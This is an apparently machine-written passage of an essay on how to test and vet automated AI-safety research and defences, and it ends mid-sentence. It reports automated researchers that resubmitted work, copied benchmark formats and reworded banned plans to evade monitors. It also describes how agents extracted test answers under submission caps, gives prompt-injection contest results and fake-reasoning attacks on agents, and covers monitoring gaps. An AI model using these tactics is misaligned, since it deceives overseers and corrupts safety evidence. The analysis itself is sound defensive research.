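Before training began, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 checked each method's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A second monitor rejected code that did not match the frozen description, and the evaluator refused to score anything that had changed since approval. These checks can catch a banned step that is visible in the code, but deciding whether training data imitates a benchmark too closely takes judgement. One automated researcher planned to vary its phrasing enough to defend a benchmark's pattern as a generic one. None of the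 flagged attempts to copy a format or trick the reviewer reached the top three on a leaderboard. But the first monitor used the same model as the automated researchers, so it could miss the same problems they do.

**Review of full records.** After each run, another monitor split the AAR's record, including its private reasoning, into chunks and rated each for suspicion from 1 to 5. If any chunk was rated 4 or 5, Claude Opus 4.8 read the whole record. The 2.4% figure comes from this process, so it counts only the cheating that the monitors recognised. If they caught half of all cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 4.9%. Some AARs wrote down their intentions, which made them easier to catch. Chen and colleagues caution that their AARs were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more score-driven agent might behave worse.

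Full records are still far more useful than a finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested an AI auditor on research by automated systems. The auditor detected methodological flaws with 51% accuracy from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% with the logs and code. People may gain less from full records. Human auditors in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues had complete records but did only slightly better than guessing.

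**Limits on submissions.** Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed cheating only when the cap was extremely strict, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. To extract answers, agents picked the five test questions they were least sure about. When each question has two possible answers, an agent can find all five with six submissions, one as a baseline and one more for each question with that answer changed. Hiding the exact score would not prevent this, because agents can get the same answers from learning only whether the score improved. A cap strict enough to stop it would also leave an AAR with very little feedback for honest work.

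### How a summary of a run can mislead

In the August study, AARs proposed up to 221 methods for a single alignment failure, and the methods became more complex as each run went on. No one has time to repeat all that work, so people rely on a chart of the scores, the agent's own account or another model's summary of the logs, any of which can make a run look better than it was.

A chart of the best score so far can never go down, even if an agent spends hours resubmitting the same method. Among 150 equally good methods with independent noise, the expected number of record scores, counting the first, is

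1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/150 ≈ 5.6.

The chart would usually show several improvements even if nothing had improved. A chart of every score, with repeat submissions marked, would make this much easier to see.

An agent's written account of its results can favour a conclusion that the data does not support. In an experiment in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result best fitted a hypothesis. One agent's estimates changed no more than chance could explain, but the instruction affected its written verdicts. A program that checked only the estimates would have missed the effect on the verdicts.

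An automated researcher's account of its work can also leave out the choice that produced the result. Luo and colleagues studied two automated research systems that select which experiments to write up. Both favoured experiments with good test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak. Both sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or made up new datasets, without saying so in the paper. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had looked at test data during training or deliberately picked measures that made its results look better.

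A model's summary of the logs depends partly on what the reviewer asks for. A reviewer who believes a run went well may ask which ideas raised the score and never learn that one agent spent half its time resubmitting old work, while one who thinks the run failed may miss a useful experiment. The agents' notes can also become so full of private shorthand that neither the reviewer nor the summarising model can follow them. Reviewers should therefore read some randomly chosen parts of the raw logs before they see the scores, as well as the parts a monitor rates most suspicious.

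### Does an objective benchmark solve the problem?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could lead a developer to release a dangerous model even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming. That estimate must rely on proxies such as honesty tests, and they think people's judgement of what the proxies imply is systematically flawed.

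If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Reviewers may also miss mistakes that no human researcher would make. Once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all later work that optimises it. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but in AI safety a developer might release a dangerous model before that happens.

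Even sound papers can add up to a misleading assessment if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a model is not scheming. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the model has a 50% chance of scheming before any tests. A safe model always passes each test, while a scheming model passes with probability 1/3. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.002%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every one. The probability after ten passes is then

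0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%,

which is thousands of times higher, though no paper has reported a false result.

Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. This is a good answer for a claim about a benchmark score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, and the reported methods also did well on hidden benchmarks and on audits that played no part in choosing them.

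But the cheating they found shows how much a benchmark leaves to judgement. The scores from the 26 re-runs were genuine, and only someone who knew how many times the AAR had tried could see the problem. To identify the format-copying, a monitor had to decide how much resemblance to a benchmark was too much. The AARs that disguised banned plans were trying to influence a reviewer's judgement rather than the benchmark. AI models made these decisions instead of people, and they can be wrong too. Some of the benchmarks also rely on an AI judge to score the answers.

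The reply also covers only whether a particular fix works, not the danger of combining many results that share the same models, monitors and assumptions. Chen and colleagues accept much of this, saying that their findings apply to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure and may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

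## When an independent and inventive adversary is needed

Hidden benchmarks, frozen plans and monitors can stop an automated researcher from passing its own tests unfairly, but they can't supply an attack it never thought of or make it question its own assumptions. Researchers have usually turned to other people for both. AI systems have become much more inventive attackers since 2025, so outsiders are now needed less for their ingenuity and more for their independence.

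### People against an automated search

Public contests are a common way to recruit many inventive attackers. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early contest in which 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts to hijack three language models.

Nasr and colleagues held a contest alongside their automated attacks on published defences. Over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 challenges, an AI agent carried out a task for its user and read text that a contestant had written to try to make it do something else as well. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions and whether the attack had worked, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

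The researchers could compare people with their automated search in 29 scenarios, with the search limited to 800 queries per scenario. Each scenario was beaten by at least one person, while the search beat 20 (69%).

This compares a crowd with a single attacker. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, but the search ran only once, even though its results varied a lot from run to run. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of beating a scenario, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. A crowd can therefore get a nearly perfect score even if every member is much weaker than the search.

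Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search did, and the other two people did worse than the search. People put more effort into some scenarios than others, so these individual scores may be too low.

The paper reports that contestants beat every challenge, yet its appendix gives a success rate of 0.0% for five combinations of model and challenge. If those figures are rounded, fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked in each of those combinations, and a small team testing its own defence would probably have found no successful attack.

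The success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked with no defence and 43.7% worked with the Spotlighting defence. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Contestants may have learned how to beat one version and reused the attack on the other.

### What a larger crowd found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool. The contest's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

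Even a 0.5% success rate is easy to miss, because someone who made 100 attempts would find nothing about 61% of the time. Contestants made roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

For every model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. The contestants were still finding attacks when the contest ended, so they would presumably have found more in a longer one.

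A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Three other groups each came from a single person. Much of the benefit of a large crowd may come from the chance that it includes someone like this. If so, hiring proven attackers directly could provide much of that benefit for less money.

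### AI attackers in the same contests

Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from this contest to compare people with AI attackers. They removed the human-written attacks, had OpenAI's models write new ones and ran them against GPT-5.1. On average, GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as the people when it wrote a single attack without being able to query the target, and it did much better when it could try out drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which was trained specifically to attack, did best and substantially outperformed the people.

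*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 study with a similar result. Across 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The participants who automated their attacks may have been more skilled, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation.

Both comparisons use human averages, which obscure how well the few people who find the best attacks perform. They still show that an AI attacker can now do better than a typical contestant on a known kind of attack.

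It's less clear whether AI attackers find new kinds of attack. One of GPT-Red's most effective techniques was to write text that imitated the target's reasoning, so that the target mistook the attacker's plan for its own. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red arrived at this independently, but fake reasoning was already the most successful human strategy in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

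GPT-Red can adapt to a system it has not seen. The researchers gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red developed an attack in the simulation, then used the attack on the real agent. It achieved all three goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

Replaying recorded human attacks cannot replace testing with human attackers. GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded human attack from the contest, except one that the scoring program had wrongly counted as a success. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. That rate is low, but it better indicates how the model would fare against someone who adapts. Once a contest ends, its attacks become a static attack set that developers can train against.

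### A flaw that experts had missed

The best evidence that AI can be inventive comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering it as a standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

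Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, whose researchers include some of HAWK's designers, also describes the finding as a weakness in the scheme.

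Mythos did have a lead. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether HAWK contained one that an attacker could reach. Mythos read this work, found such a symmetry and turned it into an attack. Human experts had the same lead but had not done this, so the result is much harder to dismiss as a recombination of known tricks than the attack algorithms in the Claudini experiments.

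HAWK was also an unusually good target for an AI system. Its design was public, and a program could check the attack by testing whether it recovered a key. A defence for an AI agent can have the same advantages if its developers share the code and the agent's log shows whether an attack worked.

Mythos's second result was much harder to check. AES, a widely used cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong the full cipher is. Mythos improved the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. Even the improved attack requires far too much computation to run, so people had to check the mathematics. Mythos took a week to find the method, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A team that asks an AI system for inventive objections to a safety result could face the same problem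 if the objections are arguments rather than working attacks.

### Why a second copy may add little

Claude did not search seriously in its first attempts to break AES. It wrote that it had found nothing because there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. If an AAR wrote the same about its own defence, a reader would mistake it for evidence that the defence had passed the test.

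More copies might well have reached the same conclusion, since they would have started with the same belief. A researcher who was not a cryptographer solved the problem by telling Claude that the models assumed the task was impossible and needed prompting. Claude then rewrote its working instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher had to send three more messages to stop Claude from hunting for simple attacks or switching to another cipher. None of the messages contained cryptography, so a program could have sent them, but somebody first had to doubt Claude's conclusion.

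A second copy of the model helped with HAWK. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another kept pursuing it and found a way to make it work. A copy can recover an idea that the first agent dropped too early, but it is less likely to help when the model tends to conclude that no such idea exists.

Agents with the same starting point tend to search in the same places, as Wen and colleagues' agents did when they had no assigned directions. Using a different company's model doesn't reliably prevent this. In the Claudini experiments, Claude and Kimi reached the same attack algorithm.

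Models from different companies also share weaknesses to attack. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had worked in their contest and tried them on the other models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. But none of the attacks that had worked on the weaker model Qwen3 VL broke Claude Opus 4.5. These results suggest that misleading text that gets past one model may also get past a monitor or judge from another company, though they don't measure whether two AI attackers overlook the same attack.

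An AAR can widen its own search by assigning each copy a different direction, restarting searches that stall and requiring a fresh attempt whenever a copy reports that nothing can be found. It can also practise on more than one defence. In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several models with different strengths encouraged it to look for the particular weaknesses of each. An AAR that practises only on its own defence is therefore likely to find a narrower range of attacks.

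### When access matters more than ingenuity

An outsider can change the assessment of a safety result without finding a new attack. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In October, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public.

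Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

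The conclusion stayed the same, but the reason for it is just as important. If the risk is low because a model can't do much harm, the finding may not hold for the next, more capable model. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to expect that.

METR later received much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It saw a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic had not published. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

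Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a fourth case of unauthorised access, and that staff discovered the gap only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

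An AI system could read withheld examples too, and the August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but Claude is the subject of the assessment, so it can't give readers the assurance that an independent reviewer could.

### How independent is an external evaluator?

SE Gyges (2026), a critic who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be one because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and social ties that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

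These are good reasons not to treat METR's agreement as proof that a company is safe, but weaker reasons to dismiss its criticisms, because close ties would normally make a reviewer more lenient. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods and monitoring are therefore more informative than its agreement that the risk was low.

The terms of access matter as much as the evaluator's motives. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers may never hear about a review that a company vetoes. For the November work, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

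In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't weigh for themselves. An evaluator with deep access can check more evidence, but readers may have to take more of its findings on trust.

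### Ways to bring in an outsider before publication

Authors can bring in another research team, a model from a different developer, paid contestants or an external evaluator. The table compares them on cost, access, secrecy and the incentive to report a failure.

| Outsider | Cost | Access | Secrecy | Incentive to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another research team | Often weeks of skilled work | Can include code, weights and logs | Easy within one organisation, otherwise needs an agreement | Strong for rivals, weaker for colleagues |
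| A model from another developer | From hundreds of dollars to about $100,000 | Whatever the authors supply | Good if the model runs on the authors' computers | No career at stake, but depends on who instructs it |
| Paid contest or bounty | $20,000 to $40,000 in prizes in the two contests above, plus running costs | Usually limited to watching the system's behaviour | Hard to keep the attacks secret | Strong, because contestants earn money by breaking the system |
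| External evaluator | Specialist staff, possibly for months | Can include private records | Good for the authors, but readers may see little | Depends on funding, ties and the right to publish |

A rival research team has good reason to look hard for a flaw, because it can publish a paper about a defence it has broken. Tramèr and colleagues published one about breaking 13 defences. Colleagues in the same organisation can start sooner and see more, but a failed result may embarrass their employer or delay a release. Managers can reduce the pressure to overlook flaws by choosing a team that does not report to the authors and giving it credit for any flaw it finds. The work can take a lot of time. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the testing team spent 240 person-hours on five models.

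Authors can make it easier for outsiders to test their defences. Nasr and colleagues advise them to release their code and provide an easy way for people to query the defence. They also recommend giving attackers the details of any defence in place, which the contestants in their own study did not have.

**A model from another developer** is usually the cheapest option. FAR.AI broke two leading models for under $300 each, although a search as ambitious as the one for HAWK cost about $100,000. The model has no career interest in the result, but it follows its instructions. If an AAR writes those instructions, sets the budget and decides which results to report, the second model adds little independence. Someone else should control those choices and keep a record of every run. Sending an unpublished defence to another company's service reveals it to that company, so authors who worry about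 secrecy can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

**Paid contestants** have the clearest incentive to find failures. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, prize money was about $4.60 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the models and judging the results. A contest can sometimes run before publication. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that covered 22 models, including several unreleased at the time, and hid their names from the participants.

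The organisers still decide what a contest can find. Nasr and colleagues rewarded short attacks, which encouraged contestants to keep improving attacks that already worked. Their scoring program also made mistakes, so human judges had to settle appeals. Companies whose models were being tested helped design the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Contestants still had every reason to break those models, but they could attack them only in the scenarios provided.

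A contest that finds no successful attacks is hard to interpret, because the best attackers may have stayed away or found the prize too small. Organisers can include, as a positive control, a system that others have already broken, and report how many people made a serious attempt. They also have to control how the attacks are shared afterwards. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and shared the full data with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. They published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

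A contest can't easily test a claim that depends on private records, such as the claim that a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Testing it requires an external evaluator who can read the records and is free to publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows one way to reduce the harm from secrecy. METR read the unredacted report, and its review covers what Anthropic removed for the public version. The parties should agree on the evaluator's access, fee and right to publish before the review starts, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

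### Which results need an independent tester?

A reader can check a working attack without trusting whoever found it. Anyone with the code can run Anthropic's attack on HAWK, and it would work just as well if a rival or one of HAWK's own designers had found it. The same is true when an AAR breaks its own defence.

When an automated researcher finds nothing, readers have to trust that it searched thoroughly. It may have given up because it assumed, as Claude first did with AES, that there was nothing to find. A party outside its control should repeat or extend the search before a paper presents the failure to find anything as evidence of safety.

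How inventive the adversary must be depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a defence stops known kinds of prompt injection, a strong AI attacker under separate control may be enough. If the claim is that the defence stops attacks in general, skilled people should also try to break it, because it has not yet been shown that AI attackers can reliably replace the few people who find the most original attacks. An evaluator testing a claim that a company's monitoring is adequate may need little inventiveness but a great deal of access.

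## Putting the tests in order and deciding which to require

A team should run the cheap tests first, so that it doesn't pay outsiders to attack a defence that a short script could have broken. It should also check that an attack works properly before drawing conclusions from the attack's failure.

### A working order

If a test refutes the claim, the team doesn't publish until it has withdrawn the claim or changed the method. If the claim fails only under some conditions, the team can narrow it to the others. If the test itself was faulty, the team has learned nothing about the claim and must repair the test.

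| Step | Stops publication | Narrows the claim | Sends the work back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the claim and threat model | No possible result could refute the claim | The team can't afford to test so strong an attacker | The threat model omits the attacker's access, knowledge or budget |
| Run the mechanical checks | A simple attack already refutes the claim | The attack works only near the top of the stated budget | A stronger attack does worse than a weaker one |
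| Let an agent attack | An attack works within the threat model | The attack works only on some models or tasks | The agent can't break a defence that others have broken |
| Run the relearning or held-out test | The knowledge returns, or the safety gain disappears | The claim holds only up to some amount of retraining, or for some kinds of data | The control model also learns the answers |
| Measure power on planted flaws | Nothing at this step | The test misses one kind of flaw | The test misses most flaws or flags many sound cases |
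| Hand the result to outsiders | They refute the claim | They find a serious weakness just outside the threat model | They can't get the code to run |

Measuring a test's power comes late because it takes many repeat runs and is of little use if the result has already failed that test. A single positive control takes far fewer runs and should accompany every attack from the start.

Narrowing the claim is the outcome most open to abuse. A team that narrows its claim after every failed test will eventually have one that fits its data, whether or not the claim is true. The team should therefore write down the narrower claim and test it again with new questions and new random seeds.

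### An unlearning paper from start to finish

The prices in this example are real, but everything else is invented. An agent-hour costs $22, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues paid in April 2026, including compute. An hour of a human researcher's time costs $150, which is what Chen and colleagues paid that August. Chen and colleagues put an agent-hour at about $4, but that covers use of the language model and not the processors that train other models.

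A small university team has a method for making a 7-billion-parameter model forget a hazardous subject in biology. An AAR did most of the development, and the team plans to release the model's weights.

The draft paper claims that the method "removes the subject from the weights". The threat model assumes an attacker who downloads the model, knows the method, has texts on the subject but not the answers to the test questions, and can fine-tune for 2,000 steps. The team decides in advance that the claim is false if the retrained model scores more than 10 points above a control model that never learned the subject. It will use 157 questions, as Deeb and Roger did, which is enough that chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points. It also adopts their limit on side effects, which allows unlearning to reduce the model's accuracy on other subjects by at most 5% of its original value.

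**Mechanical checks.** *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice scores alone can overstate how well unlearning worked. The team therefore also collects free-text answers, which a judge model marks. People then mark a sample of the same answers and find that the judge marked 30% of the correct ones as wrong, which made the unlearning look better than it was. The work goes back for revision, and the team replaces the judge.

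*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* showed that models built to resist fine-tuning can still fall to simpler attacks, so the AAR spends 80 hours trying to extract the answers without fine-tuning. It gets correct answers to 7% of the questions, no more than from the control model. The same search recovers 40% from a model unlearned with an older method, which shows that the attack works, so the claim survives this test.

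In the relearning test, the team retrains mostly on questions about the same subject, since *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* found that unlearned models resist this less well than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. After 2,000 steps, the unlearned model scores 58% and the control 31%. The gap is 27 points, so the claim that the method removes the subject is false.

But at 500 steps, the gap was 4 points. The team considers claiming that the model resists 500 steps of fine-tuning, but it picked that number after seeing the results, so it writes down the new claim and repeats the test with fresh questions and five new seeds. The largest gap is 8 points, so the narrower claim stands.

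**Planted flaws.** A researcher in another group prepares 20 models from which someone who knows how the knowledge was hidden can recover it within 500 steps, and 10 that never had it. The team's test catches 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags one of the 10. If 20% of such claims are true to begin with, a pass raises the probability to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

So the claim is still more likely to be false than true, even though it has passed.

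An outside research group receives the weights and code, and can't recover the knowledge within 500 steps either. But it finds that the model answers well when the prompt contains a textbook passage on the subject. Supplying a passage is outside the threat model, so this doesn't refute the claim. The original team still adds the finding to the paper, because readers might otherwise assume that the model can't help with the subject at all.

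| Step (invented example) | Agent-hours | Human hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | 2 | 8 | $1,244 |
| Mechanical checks | 15 | 4 | $930 |
| Agent's attack | 80 | 4 | $2,360 |
| Relearning test, run twice | 90 | 6 | $2,880 |
| Planted flaws | 150 | 12 | $5,100 |
| Outside group | 50 | 40 | $7,100 |
| **Total** | **387** | **74** | **$19,614** |

Agents work 84% of the hours but account for only 43% of the cost. The main benefit of this order is that the team learned its original claim was false before it had spent 40% of the money. At $4 an hour the agents would cost $1,548, excluding the processors, which somebody would still have to pay for. The $22 figure may also be too low for this model, because Wen and colleagues trained models with at most 4 billion parameters.

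### What each test would be like as a requirement

A conference or journal that made these tests compulsory would have to check that authors had run them, avoid turning away sound work, and expect authors to design methods around whatever it asked for. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Requirement | Cost | Checking compliance | Risk of rejecting sound work | How soon authors would optimise against it |
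|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | A few hours | Easy, apart from whether it is realistic | Low | At once, by choosing a weak attacker |
| Mechanical checks | Low | A script can do most of it | Moderate for unusual defences | Soon |
| Agent-written attacks | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Needs logs and a positive control | Low if the attack stays within the threat model | Soon, unless the attacker keeps changing |
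| Relearning test | Low to moderate | Easy with the weights | Low with a control model | They already do |
| Held-out benchmark | Low to run, high to build | Needs someone to keep it secret | Moderate if it tests more than the paper claims | As soon as the questions leak |
| Planted flaws | High | Needs a separate planter | Low, because it grades the test | Soon if testers reuse the flaws |

The relearning test shows how quickly authors respond. Deeb and Roger published their relearning test in October 2024. By May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) had presented an unlearning method designed to withstand relearning, and it was not the first such method. The new methods are an improvement if they remove more knowledge, but some may only slow fine-tuning down.

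Whether a required test rejects sound work depends on its pass mark. *TamperBench* takes a single script to run, so it would be easy to require. It attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and scored the harmfulness of their replies from 0 to 1. Every model's worst score was above 0.74, so a rule that models must resist all nine attacks would have excluded all 21, including five with added defences.

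Small details of the scoring matter too. *TamperBench* counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a general exam. Without that limit, one attack counted as highly successful even though it had cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 18%, leaving it much less useful to a criminal. TAR, the defence trained against simulated fine-tuning, also lowered the exam score. Before any attack, the model with TAR scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended one.

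For AI agents, a requirement to pass would not exclude every defence, because some system-level defences held up against *AutoDojo*. The benchmark would also be easy to require, since it needs only a few queries to a language model. But its attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request was vague, so authors who could choose their own test tasks could improve their scores just by writing precise requests.

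### The case for requiring tests

Panfilov and colleagues, who had agents write attack algorithms in the Claudini experiments, think the "minimum bar" for any new defence should be surviving such attacks. Researchers have long agreed that a defence should be tested against attacks tailored to it, and Panfilov and colleagues argue that agents can now automate that work. They conclude that "if a method cannot survive autoresearch-driven attacks, its robustness claims are not credible". Their argument is stronger because the agents mostly recombined published methods, which real attackers can also do.

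They would hold attack papers to a similar standard, with authors tuning the older attacks before comparing a new one with them.

Another reason is that readers can't tell which of two defences is better when authors choose their own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that papers on tamper-resistant models often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other teams found that the best methods resisted several hundred.

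Authors also leave out information that readers need, even when including it would take almost no effort. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025. Only seven mentioned the evaluators' access and resources, and none covered them fully. Only three gave any details of how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

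### The case against

Carlini and colleagues warned against following their 2019 checklist mechanically. They called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy every item, and they thought a completely ineffective defence could satisfy them all. They also expected the common mistakes to change, so a fixed list would gradually come to test for errors that authors no longer made.

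Nasr and colleagues regard surviving automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient for a robust defence, and they warn defenders not to treat their attacks as a target. Surviving such attacks could still be a minimum requirement, but defenders soon train against a test they know in advance. Panfilov and colleagues' proposal is less vulnerable to this than a fixed attack set, because an agent can write new attacks for each defence. It would still lose much of its value if every author used the same agent and starting library.

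Requiring one test can also lead researchers to neglect others. The models that failed against simple attacks not involving fine-tuning came from researchers who had concentrated on fine-tuning, and nobody had systematically tried the simpler attacks on them. A conference that required only a fine-tuning test would have encouraged the same omission.

A requirement may do nothing if nobody checks it. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,689 papers on animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE*. The journal asked half the authors to complete a reporting checklist, but nobody compared the checklists with the papers. No paper in either group met every item. Only one of the 38 items improved. The share of papers that properly described how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%.

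Enforcement seems to help. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compares 80 animal studies in *Nature*, which made a checklist mandatory, and *Cell*, which didn't. Reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample-size calculations improved at least three times as much in *Nature*. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the two journals may have differed in other ways. Both studies also measured reporting, which is easier to change than whether the results are true.

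### Requiring a report instead of a pass

Many of these objections apply to requiring authors to pass the tests, but are much weaker against requiring them to report the results. Under a reporting rule, authors would state for each test whether they ran it, what they found and, if they skipped it, why. Carlini and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that authors who depart from their advice on severe flaws may wish to justify the decision. An unusual but sound defence could then fail a test and still be published with an explanation.

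A defence that fails a strong test may also be worth publishing for a narrower purpose. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they say detectors are easy to install and can still block unsophisticated attacks. A paper that reported the failure and claimed only these benefits for its detector would be accurate, but a rule against publishing any defence an agent can break would exclude it.

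Small teams gain the most from a reporting rule. A team that can't spend $19,614 could stop after the relearning test, having spent about $7,400, and report that it couldn't afford to measure power or hire outsiders. Its paper should then make a weaker claim, but it needn't be rejected. Releasing working code and models would also help by saving outsiders a lot of time. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who broke a set of 2018 image-classifier defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Conferences could also run the more expensive tests for teams that can't afford them.

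Hazardous results need some secrecy, because a full report might include a working attack or dangerous knowledge that was supposed to have been removed from the model. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details and letting evaluators describe their backgrounds anonymously. Authors can usually still publish the attacker's access, the budget, the number of attempts and the success rate. They should give the attacks themselves to a trusted outsider who can confirm the figures. If the attack works on a model whose weights are not yet public, the safest course is to delay the release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

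Under a reporting rule, reviewers will still prefer papers with good numbers, so authors will still have a reason to optimise against the tests. Some authors will report tests carelessly or falsely, and the *PLOS ONE* trial suggests that a form nobody checks changes little. A sensible compromise is to require a report on every test and have reviewers or a program verify a few important items, such as the positive control and the number of attempts. Even under this rule, a paper should not make a claim that its own tests have refuted.

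### How to word a null result

According to Nasr and colleagues, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so a report of a null result should describe the attempt, including who attacked, what access and knowledge they had, how much they spent and what they didn't try.

"Black-box access" alone is too vague. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see a model's output probabilities from those who see only the text, and the probabilities can guide an attack. The budget should be in units that readers can compare, such as attempts, training steps, hours or dollars.

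For the invented unlearning paper, a bad sentence would be:

> Our method removes hazardous knowledge and is robust to relearning attacks.

It makes a claim that the team's own test refuted, and it names no attacker. A good sentence would be:

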